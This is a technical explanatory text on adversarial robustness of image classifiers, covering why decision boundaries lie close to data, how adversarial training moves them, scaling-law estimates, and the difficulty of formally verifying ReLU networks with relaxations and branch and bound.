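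These theorems are better evidence for a mechanism than for any particular distance, and it is harder to say how much of the closeness in real image classifiers they explain. Lyu and Li's results cover deep networks, but the proofs that training ends at a fragile network cover only two layers. The conditions on the data are also severe at realistic sizes. If the data have 3,072 dimensions and form very tight clusters with centres exactly at right angles to one another, the assumption of Frei and colleagues allows at most nine clusters. Nine clusters would bring the boundary closer by a factor of about three, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

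### Averaged features

The way individual units learn may explain this fragility. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) study similar clusters, with centres of length 1 at right angles to one another. They conjecture that when training starts from very small weights, each active ReLU unit turns towards the average of all the centres in one class instead of learning an individual cluster.

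Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and the first 100 coordinates measure how strongly an input resembles each cluster's centre. The averaged network sums the class A and class B coordinates separately, sets any negative sum to zero, and subtracts the class B sum from the class A sum. At the centre of a class A cluster, the score is 1. Lowering every class A coordinate by 0.01 and raising every class B coordinate by 0.01 makes both sums 0.5, which puts the input on the boundary. The l2 length of this change is only 0.1, and with K clusters the corresponding change has length 1/√K.

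Min and Vidal then propose a different activation, the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. Their polynomial ReLU multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, so the output is much smaller when the two point in different directions. In the example above, the same change of length 0.1 lowers the score of a network with one unit per cluster only from 1 to about 0.97 if the network raises each coordinate to the third power. For any number of clusters, this kind of network withstands changes of up to about 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres and so the most any classifier could achieve.

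The activation also affects which direction a unit learns. Suppose a unit's weights are 30 degrees from one class A centre and 60 degrees from another. With ordinary ReLU, both centres pull on the unit equally, and it turns towards their average, 45 degrees from each. With the third power, each centre's pull is proportional to the squared cosine of its angle, so the nearer centre pulls three times as hard and the unit turns towards it.

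Min and Vidal prove the robustness figures for networks they construct by hand, and they conjecture that training reaches those networks. They support the conjecture with a partial theorem about the early phase of training and with experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, where the ordinary ReLU units learned the class averages and the polynomial units learned all ten centres. Polynomial ReLU also made shallow networks more robust to attack when classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, although the units did not learn the individual digits. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal have since proved that training with polynomial ReLU finds robust solutions on clustered data. That proof also concerns shallow networks, and it assumes infinitely small training steps, so it does not show how many steps real training would need.

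*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves the conjecture about ordinary ReLU for clusters with centres exactly at right angles. Unlike the KKT results, the proof follows gradient descent over a finite number of steps, so the fragility does not depend on unlimited training. The paper also shows that if the network learns to identify the individual cluster and not just the class, its units learn separate centres, and the resulting two-class classifier is about as robust as the data allow. Training on class labels alone does not require the network to distinguish clusters within a class. More detailed labels also improved robustness in the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but ordinary training sets often lack this information.

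### Near boundaries along useful features

Averaging is one version of a broader explanation that attributes adversarial examples to the features a network uses to tell classes apart. A feature is any pattern in the input that helps predict the label. It is non-robust if a small change to the input can erase or reverse it. Li and colleagues connect their work to earlier studies of such features, including one by Ilyas and colleagues (2019).

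The boundary can be close to the data only in directions to which the score is sensitive. In the unused dimensions that Melamed and colleagues study, this sensitivity is left over from the random starting weights and has no predictive value. On the features account, the network is sensitive to a pattern because it helps classify the training data.

These causes need different remedies. Smaller starting weights or regularization can remove sensitivity that serves no purpose, but they are less likely to remove sensitivity to a useful feature, because the training loss rises if the network stops using that feature. This may be why smaller starting weights had little effect on attacks within the data dimensions of MNIST.

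The averaged direction in the cluster example is a useful feature in this sense. It classifies new examples correctly, and training with cross-entropy does little to replace it with 100 separate ones. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks do something similar but more complicated, combining many local, meaningful features of an image into one that predicts the class well but is easy to disturb.

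## How far does training against attacks move the boundary?

Adversarial training makes the loss depend on more than the training examples themselves. Before each update an attack perturbs the examples, and the update then lowers the loss at the perturbed copies. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all changes δ of size at most ε.

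Here x is an image, y its label and L the loss, usually cross-entropy. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a one-step attack for this, and Madry and colleagues (2017) used several steps, which became the standard form.

Ordinary training can lower the loss by making the scores steeper, without moving the boundary. The new loss prevents this when the boundary is within ε of an example. With two classes, the worst perturbed copy of that example is on the wrong side of the boundary, so its loss is above 0.69 and steeper scores raise it. To bring the loss near zero, training has to push the boundary more than ε away from the example.

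### One update, and why it guarantees nothing

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. Epsilon is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, so no pixel value may change by more than about 3% of its range. One update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each.
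2. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights by one gradient step that lowers the loss at the perturbed images.

The attack makes each update about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

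An attack that takes ten gradient ascent steps from a random start may not find the highest loss within ε of the input. The loss it finds is therefore only a lower bound on the maximum, and training that lowers this bound does not necessarily lower the maximum.

Training against a weak attack can leave a network with no robustness to a stronger one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, an attack that takes a single step of full size. At an epsilon of 2/255, accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack was 75%. At 12/255, the network classified 80% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. FGSM's single step moves every pixel value by the full epsilon, so it tests only one corner of the permitted box around the image. A network can classify that corner correctly even when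 the decision boundary passes between the corner and the image.

Attacks with more steps make this collapse less likely, but the measured robustness still depends on the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.6%, but its accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 48.2% to 60.1% depending on the attack. Even an exact maximum would prove robustness only at the training examples, not at the new inputs users care about.

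### How a change in the weights moves the boundary

Adversarial training lowers a loss, and any movement of the boundary is a side effect. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for that movement.

Let φ(x, θ) be the margin of the correct class at an input x, and suppose it is positive. Let x* be the nearest boundary point and R its distance from x. The margin at x* is zero. Now change the weights slightly, so that the margin at x* rises to a small positive number a. The point x* is no longer on the boundary, because the correct class now wins there, and the boundary has moved farther out. If the margin falls by s per unit of distance near x*, the boundary is now about a/s farther away. As a gradient with respect to the weights, this is

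∇_θ R = ∇_θ φ(x*, θ) / ‖∇_x φ(x*, θ)‖.

The numerator describes how the margin at x* responds to each weight. The denominator is how steeply the margin changes with the input at x*, measured in the dual norm. For l2 distances, this is the Euclidean length of the input gradient, and for l-infinity distances, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 from the first section can be used to check the formula. The point (3, 4) is 4 from the boundary, and its nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The margin there changes by 0.6 per unit of the first weight, 0.8 per unit of the second and 1 per unit of the offset. Dividing these by the steepness, 5, gives the rates at which the distance changes, which are 0.12, 0.16 and 0.2. Raising the offset from −5 to −4 should therefore add 0.2 to the distance, and the new distance is indeed 21/5, or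 4.2. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 should add 0.012, but the new distance is 4.011 rather than 4.012 because the formula holds only for very small changes.

The formula also correctly gives no change in distance when we scale the two weights and the offset together. Increasing all three by 1% changes the distance by 0.01 × (0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 − 0.2 × 5), which is zero.

In a deep network, the formula holds under two conditions. The margin must be smooth at x*, which fails on the folds of a ReLU network, and x* must move smoothly as the weights change. If a different piece of the boundary becomes the nearest one, x* jumps. Xu and colleagues point out that the formula still holds for a boundary point that is only locally the nearest, and in practice a search can't be guaranteed to find a closer one.

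### Why one example's gain can be another's loss

Moving a boundary away from an example on one side can bring it closer to an example on the other. In the linear classifier, the class B point (0, 0) has the same nearest boundary point as (3, 4), so any small movement of the boundary away from one brings it closer to the other by the same amount.

Examples of the same class can also compete. Like (3, 4), the point (0, 5) belongs to class A. It lies at a distance of 3 from the boundary, and its nearest boundary point is (−1.8, 2.6). Raising the first weight by 0.1 tilts the boundary, moving it 0.012 farther from (3, 4) but 0.036 closer to (0, 5). This happens because the first coordinate of the nearest boundary point is positive for (3, 4) and negative for (0, 5). A deep network has far more weights to adjust, but each weight affects many regions of the input space, so similar conflicts can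 arise between examples that have little in common.

Adversarial training does nothing specific to avoid them. Its update depends on the loss at perturbed copies of the training examples, which are usually not the boundary points nearest to those examples. It also uses the same epsilon for every example, no matter how close the boundary already is.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the boundary moves the wrong way. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and applied a single adversarial update to each. They then used the formula to compute how the boundary moved relative to the examples used in that update. Among examples less than 8/255 from the boundary, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second became more vulnerable because the boundary moved closer to them. These figures cover only one update on one batch,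 and they leave out examples for which the search didn't find a good boundary point.

### Training on the distance itself

The obvious remedy is to include the distance to the boundary in the loss. Early attempts used substitutes for this distance because nobody had a practical way to compute its gradient. Xu and colleagues report that Elsayed and colleagues (2018) estimated the distance from the slope at the clean image, which is inaccurate when the boundary curves. Ding and colleagues (2020) came closer to optimizing the distance itself with MMA (max-margin adversarial training, where "margin" means distance). MMA searches for the boundary point nearest each example and lowers the cross-entropy loss there. This tends to increase the average distance, but MMA treats the steepness in the gradient's denominator as a constant, so it does not follow the true gradient. It also gives no priority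 to the examples nearest the boundary.

Xu and colleagues' own method, DyART, uses the formula directly. It adds a penalty of e^(−αR)/α to the ordinary loss for each correctly classified example whose distance R to the boundary is below a cut-off. The penalty falls more steeply at small R, so training gives more weight to increasing the distance for examples close to the boundary. Searching for the nearest boundary with each rival class would be too slow, so DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth function of all the rival scores that is never lower. This gives a "soft" boundary that is always at least as close to the example as the real one, and DyART can find it with one search, whatever the number of classes.

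The comparison used CIFAR-10, with the same architecture for every method and no extra data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, under AutoAttack except in the first column, at three sizes of l-infinity change. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, and GAIRAT gives more weight to examples that an attack can break in few steps.

| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
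|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7 | 79.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 74.2 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 76.7 | 38.2 | 7.6 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 79.2 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

DyART did best at 8/255, but it beat plain adversarial training by only 1.5 points and TRADES by only 0.4, and TRADES was ahead at 16/255. The MMA and GAIRAT figures come from a competitor's reruns and may not show either method at its best. Still, GAIRAT's result suggests that concentrating on vulnerable examples can backfire when vulnerability is measured poorly, as GAIRAT relies on the number of steps an attack needs, which is only a rough guide to distance from the boundary.

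DyART's small gain is surprising, because it did reduce the conflict. On the ordinarily trained network, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the most vulnerable examples, compared with 29.2% under adversarial training. DyART may give too little extra influence to examples close to the boundary. With the published settings (α = 3 and a cut-off of 16/255), an example at the cut-off still has 83% of the influence of one right at the boundary, if distances are on the usual scale from 0 to 1. It may also be that conflicting movement on the training examples is not the main obstacle. When Xu and colleagues added generated images to the training set, DyART's accuracy at 8/255 rose to 63.9%, a much larger gain than from any change of method in the table.

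Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a different approach, curvature regularization, in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019). It penalises rapid changes in the slope of the loss around each example. To see why this might help, suppose the margin at an image is 1 and starts to fall at a rate of 2 per unit of distance. The boundary is 0.5 away if that rate stays constant, but only 0.27 away if the rate grows by 12 per unit. Removing the curvature would nearly double the distance without changing the margin or the slope at the image. It would not help where the margin already falls steeply at the image.

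In measurements by Paiton and colleagues, plain adversarial training moved the boundary outwards and flattened it, especially in the directions that attacks find.

### How many examples would it take to cover the space?

Adversarial training tries to make the network right in a ball of radius ε around each training example. Robustness on new inputs requires the network to be right within ε of every image that might occur. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the balls around the training examples cover almost none of this larger set.

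Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model the images of each class as a k-dimensional sheet in a d-dimensional space. All points within ε of the sheet form a tube around it. Suppose the sheet is flat, with four dimensions and sides of length 10ε, in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10. A regular grid of 10,000 training examples can put every point of the sheet within ε of an example. Their bound implies that covering the whole tube with balls of radius ε takes at least 2.4 billion examples. The 10,000 balls that cover the sheet fill less than 0.0005% of the tube.

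The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is close to its outer surface. Take a point that is 0.99ε from the sheet. A training example covers this point only if it lies within about 0.14ε of the nearest point on the sheet, since 0.99² + 0.14² is about 1. Almost every point in the tube is at least this far from the sheet, so the examples would have to be far denser than covering the sheet alone requires. The number needed grows roughly as (d − k)^(k/2), which is exponential in k, the dimension of the sheet.

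Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare this with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For two parallel flat sheets, one per class, a learner guaranteed to be right only inside balls around its examples needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier to protect the same tube, which is about a thousand times as many when k = 20. The region that a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns to each example extends away from the sheet, so it covers the points that a ball misses.

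This argument is about the worst case, in which the network behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. A real network doesn't, and the accuracies in the table above were measured on test images not used in training. The theorem shows that success inside the balls can't explain robustness on new images, not that adversarial training must fail. That robustness has to come from the way the network generalises, and nobody has a guarantee for that.

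Training that moves the boundary as far as possible in one norm can still leave it close in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 3 and the space has about 784 dimensions, the best boundary in the l2 norm is a sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both classes. The best boundary in the l-infinity norm comes within an l2 distance of about 0.1 of the inner sphere. They prove that this gap widens with the square root of the number of dimensions.

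### What more data and computing have bought

If robustness on new images depends on generalisation, more training data should help, and it has. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million samples, drawing on 300 million distinct CIFAR-10-style images from a generative model, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% empirical robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The previous best robust accuracy was about 71%. For about 20 of every 100 test images, the network classifies the clean image correctly but AutoAttack still finds the decision boundary within 8/255.

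MeanSparse, a 2024 method for improving networks that are already trained, raised this network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% at the same norm and epsilon. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) score only 27% to 64% at this setting, but *VanillaBench* includes neither of these stronger results. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the usual epsilon is half as large, 4/255 in the l-infinity norm. The robust models there score 26% to 64%, and one of the strongest, a Swin-L network with MeanSparse applied, has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy.

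To find out how far scale alone could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants from the fit. (This α has nothing to do with the one in DyART.) Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become. Better generated images lower E, though not to zero. With perfect images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

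Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The estimate is a long extrapolation, to about four billion times the computation of the largest run behind the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations by their own method of counting. They also used the fitted formula to choose a network for the previous record's computing budget, and it beat that record by about one point with less than a third of the weights. That result supports the formula as a guide to the next step, but is much weaker evidence of where the curve ends. A better training method or architecture would also change the formula's constants.

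The plateau may exist because people can't recognise the original class in some attacked images either, rather than because the networks are weak. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed images that their best network got wrong, and on average they named the original class for only about 64% of them. Assuming they would recognise every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%, close to the fitted plateau. They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of another class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

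The sample was only three people from the same laboratory, and the match with the plateau could be a coincidence. But the invalid images show a problem with the target. If a change of 8/255 really turns a horse into something else, a correct decision boundary must lie within 8/255 of the original image, and training that pushes it farther away makes the classifier wrong.

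## Why is it hard to prove how far away the boundary is?

To prove that the boundary is more than ε away, a verifier has to account for every input within ε. There are infinitely many, so it computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for all of them at once. If the bound is positive, ε is a certified radius.

This bound is exact for a linear classifier and takes one line of arithmetic to compute, but a single ReLU unit is enough to make the simplest methods inexact.

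### A network with one ReLU unit

Take a network with two inputs and the margin

1.25 − x₂ − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

When x₁ is larger than x₂, the ReLU unit is on and the margin simplifies to 1.25 − x₁. When x₂ is larger, the unit is off and the margin is 1.25 − x₂. The margin is therefore 1.25 minus the larger of the two inputs. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.75, and the boundary is also 0.75 away in the l-infinity norm because one of the inputs has to reach 1.25.

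Nobody can simplify a large network by hand like this, so a verifier works from the original formula. Suppose each input can change by up to ε, so that both lie between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest method, finds a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn:

1. x₂ is at most 0.5 + ε.
2. x₁ − x₂ is between −2ε and 2ε.
3. The output of the ReLU unit is between 0 and 2ε.
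4. The margin is at least 1.25 − (0.5 + ε) − 2ε, which is 0.75 − 3ε.

The result is positive for every ε below 0.25, so IBP proves a radius of 0.25, a third of the true distance. IBP loses precision in the last step, where it combines the highest x₂ with the highest x₁ − x₂. No input produces both, because x₁ − x₂ is highest when x₂ is lowest.

The triangle relaxation bounds the unit's output in terms of its input z. Suppose z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of max(0, z) is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation replaces this line with the triangle whose corners are these three points, so the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l).

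In the example l is −2ε and u is 2ε, so the output is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of

1.25 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ε.

This is smallest when both inputs are 0.5 + ε, where it equals 0.75 − 2ε, so the triangle relaxation proves a radius of 0.375. At that corner, x₁ − x₂ is zero and the real unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows an output of ε.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is 1.25 − x₁, which is at least 0.75 − ε. If x₁ is at most x₂, it is 1.25 − x₂, which is also at least 0.75 − ε. Together the cases prove the full radius of 0.75.

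| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Radius proved | Bound at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.75 − 3ε | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 − 2ε | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| Splitting into two cases | 0.75 − ε | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.5 the prediction is robust, but IBP and the triangle relaxation both give a negative bound, so a verifier that relied on either alone would have to return "unknown". Such a verifier is incomplete, whereas a complete verifier can always determine whether a prediction is robust.

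Errors of this kind can build up from layer to layer. Suppose one layer computes the sum and the difference of two inputs, and the next computes the sum and the difference of those results. The final outputs are twice the original inputs, so their ranges are twice as wide, but IBP computes ranges four times as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, IBP overstates the width by a factor of 1,024. The triangle relaxation avoids this error because it treats weighted sums exactly, but it loses precision at the ReLU units.

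### The number of cases

A verifier needs to split a ReLU neuron into on and off cases only if the neuron is unstable, meaning it can be on for some inputs in the set and off for others. It can replace every stable neuron with a fixed linear formula. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLU neurons per network. If all of them were unstable, there would be about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Many of these patterns can't occur, but finding out which ones can is part of the verifier's task.

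There is strong reason to think no method can always avoid this growth. As Brau and colleagues report, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

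The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks based on this idea. One way to build such a network is as follows:

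1. Give the network one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Start from the point where every input is 0.5, and let each input change by up to 0.5.
2. Add one ReLU unit per clause that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause "A or not B or C", this is max(0, b − a − c).
3. For each variable x, add a penalty of max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). This is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
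4. Let the margin be the sum of all the clause outputs and penalties, minus 0.5.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the clause outputs and penalties are all zero at that assignment, and the margin is −0.5. The starting point has a positive margin, so the boundary must lie between the two.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box. Rounding each value of an input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes at least one clause false, so that clause's unit outputs 1 at the rounded point. Moving back to the original input lowers this output by at most the total distance that the clause's three variables move, and raises the penalties by at least as much. The sum therefore never drops below 1.

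So the boundary is within 0.5 of the starting point exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is small, with one ReLU unit per clause and two per variable, so a fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Four tools solved all 100 problems even on the competition's 3-SAT networks, which have up to 100 variables.

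A single adversarial example proves that a prediction is fragile, and anyone can check it by running the network, but there is no known proof of robustness that is always this short. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in the complexity class NP, while the opposite question, whether the prediction is robust, is in coNP. This is why some papers call exact verification NP-complete and others call it coNP-hard.

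An attacker asks whether some small change to the input alters the prediction, while a defender who can choose the network's weights asks whether some choice of weights makes the prediction withstand every small change. The defender's question belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP on its first level. Most complexity theorists believe that the second level contains problems harder than any in NP. This explains why defence may be harder than attack, although the form of the defender's question does not prove that it is among the hardest at its level.

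### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine relaxations with splitting, a strategy called branch and bound. They first compute a quick bound for the whole set of inputs. If that bound is inconclusive, they choose an unstable neuron, split the problem into one case where it is on and another where it is off, and compute a new bound for each.

The one-unit network shows the three ways this can go:

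- At ε = 0.3, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 0.15. This is positive, so the proof is finished without any splitting.
- At ε = 0.5, it gives −0.25. After a split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, both halves have a bound of 0.25, which completes the proof.
- At ε = 0.8, both halves have a bound of −0.05 after the split. The network reaches this value at the real input (1.3, 1.3), so the verifier has found an adversarial example.

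The method saves time whenever it can settle a problem early. With 20 unstable neurons there are about a million patterns, and a positive bound after five splits settles 32,768 of them at once. A split can also narrow the range of other neurons and make some of them stable. In the worst case, however, the verifier has to check every pattern.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits but take longer to compute, so much of the work on verifiers goes into balancing the two. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses fast linear bounds. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU unit with a straight line above or below its graph, until only the inputs remain. It then adjusts these lines by gradient steps to improve the bound, and includes the on-off condition from each split in the calculation. It handles many of these problems in parallel on graphics processors. For smaller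 networks it can also use mixed-integer programming, a general optimisation method, with a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each unstable neuron.

### What current verifiers can prove

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

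α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems, either by a proof or by a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 92%, followed by PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for five groups of networks. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Vision transformers are image classifiers built on attention, the mechanism used in language models.

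| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

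The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the problems for the tiny transformers. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, which is likely to leave most units stable. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

These figures don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary test images. The CIFAR-100 and transformer problems exclude images that a quick bounding method could already verify, which makes the remaining problems harder. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with such a method, which tends to make proofs easier.

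ReluSplitter, a tool that generates test problems, provides more direct evidence that unstable neurons matter. It rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are unstable while its outputs stay the same. On a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties, while SuperSimple, which computes similar bounds but never splits, proved 28. Hardware may explain some of this gap, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

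Bugs and rounding errors can also invalidate a proof, so an unusually good result may be a warning sign. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so the set is a poor test for false proofs. On other sets, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received one, and NeuralSAT received 94.

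Time limits also affect published certified accuracies. Ladner and colleagues include results for six convolutional networks that had certified training, which is designed to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It ran out of time on 5% of all images, and on 14.3% for the worst network, a wide one trained on CIFAR-10 for an l-infinity epsilon of 2/255. The attempts that timed out took about 35 days of machine time in total.

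This wide network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and its true robust accuracy would be 74.6% if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust. A narrower network trained for the same epsilon had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with timeouts on 6.6% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The narrower network has the better certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust, and a verifier would have to resolve more of the timeouts to determine which is.

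### Why tighter relaxations do not remove the difficulty

A sufficiently tight relaxation would make splitting unnecessary, but Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that there is a limit to how tight the fast methods then in use could get. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that these methods all bound a ReLU unit using only z, the weighted sum that enters it. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of max(0, z), so none of these methods can beat a linear program that uses the full triangle for every unit. In the one-unit network, that program proves a radius of 0.375, which can't be raised by choosing better lines above and below the graph.

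Writing the same function differently may not help either. The larger of two numbers can also be written as (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2, and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. Applying the triangle relaxation to both units gives the same radius, 0.375.

The ceiling applies only to relaxations that look at z alone. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead use the separate inputs that make up the sum. In the one-unit network, the ReLU output equals the larger input minus x₂. Since neither input can exceed 0.5 + ε, the output is at most 0.5 + ε − x₂. Substituting this into the margin gives

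1.25 − x₂ − (0.5 + ε − x₂) = 0.75 − ε.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the proof reaches the full radius of 0.75 without a split. The triangle relaxation can't do this because x₁ − x₂ does not determine x₂.

Their main theorem describes the tightest convex set for one ReLU unit whose inputs vary independently within a box. A unit with two inputs needs at most two upper inequalities. One with ten inputs can need 1,260, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. But a verifier never has to list them all. Given a candidate solution, it can find a violated inequality, if there is one, in time proportional to the number of inputs, then add it and solve the problem again.

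In experiments, a fast version of this method verified more images than the best possible method based on the triangle alone. The method still isn't exact for deep networks, because the inputs to units in later layers depend on one another and a box leaves out this dependence.

Treating several units together captures some of it, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this isn't always enough. They consider the tightest relaxation that handles all the units of a layer jointly and moves through the network one layer at a time. In their example, two inputs range from −1 to 1 and feed two ReLU units:

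u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The units can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint, (1, 1). A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so every convex relaxation of this layer includes (1, 1). The output at that point would be 0, although the network's true minimum is 1. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, the prediction would be robust on the whole square, but no convex relaxation of this layer could prove it. Splitting on both units gives the exact minimum again.

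Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that treat several consecutive layers together. If each group covers a fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, the relaxation is inexact for some network. They construct such a network by inserting layers that pass values on unchanged, until no single group includes both ends of the problem. A relaxation of the entire network at once would be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original verification problem.

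These theorems show that no fixed convex relaxation that covers only part of the network at a time is exact for every ReLU network. A particular network may still have exact bounds, and the theorems don't establish how large the error is in networks that people train. The error can be arbitrarily large, but the basic proof makes it so by scaling up the output weights, which also scales up the margin. A separate result shows that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true values.

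Mao and colleagues also show that for any ReLU network and any fixed convex set of inputs bounded by flat faces, there is an equivalent network for which the layerwise relaxation is exact. In the example above, it is enough to add a final unit that raises any output below 1 to 1. The real output is never below 1 on the permitted inputs, so the unit doesn't change it, but the relaxation can no longer return a lower value. However, whoever adds the unit must already know that the minimum is 1, which is what the verifier was supposed to find out. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the construction impractical.

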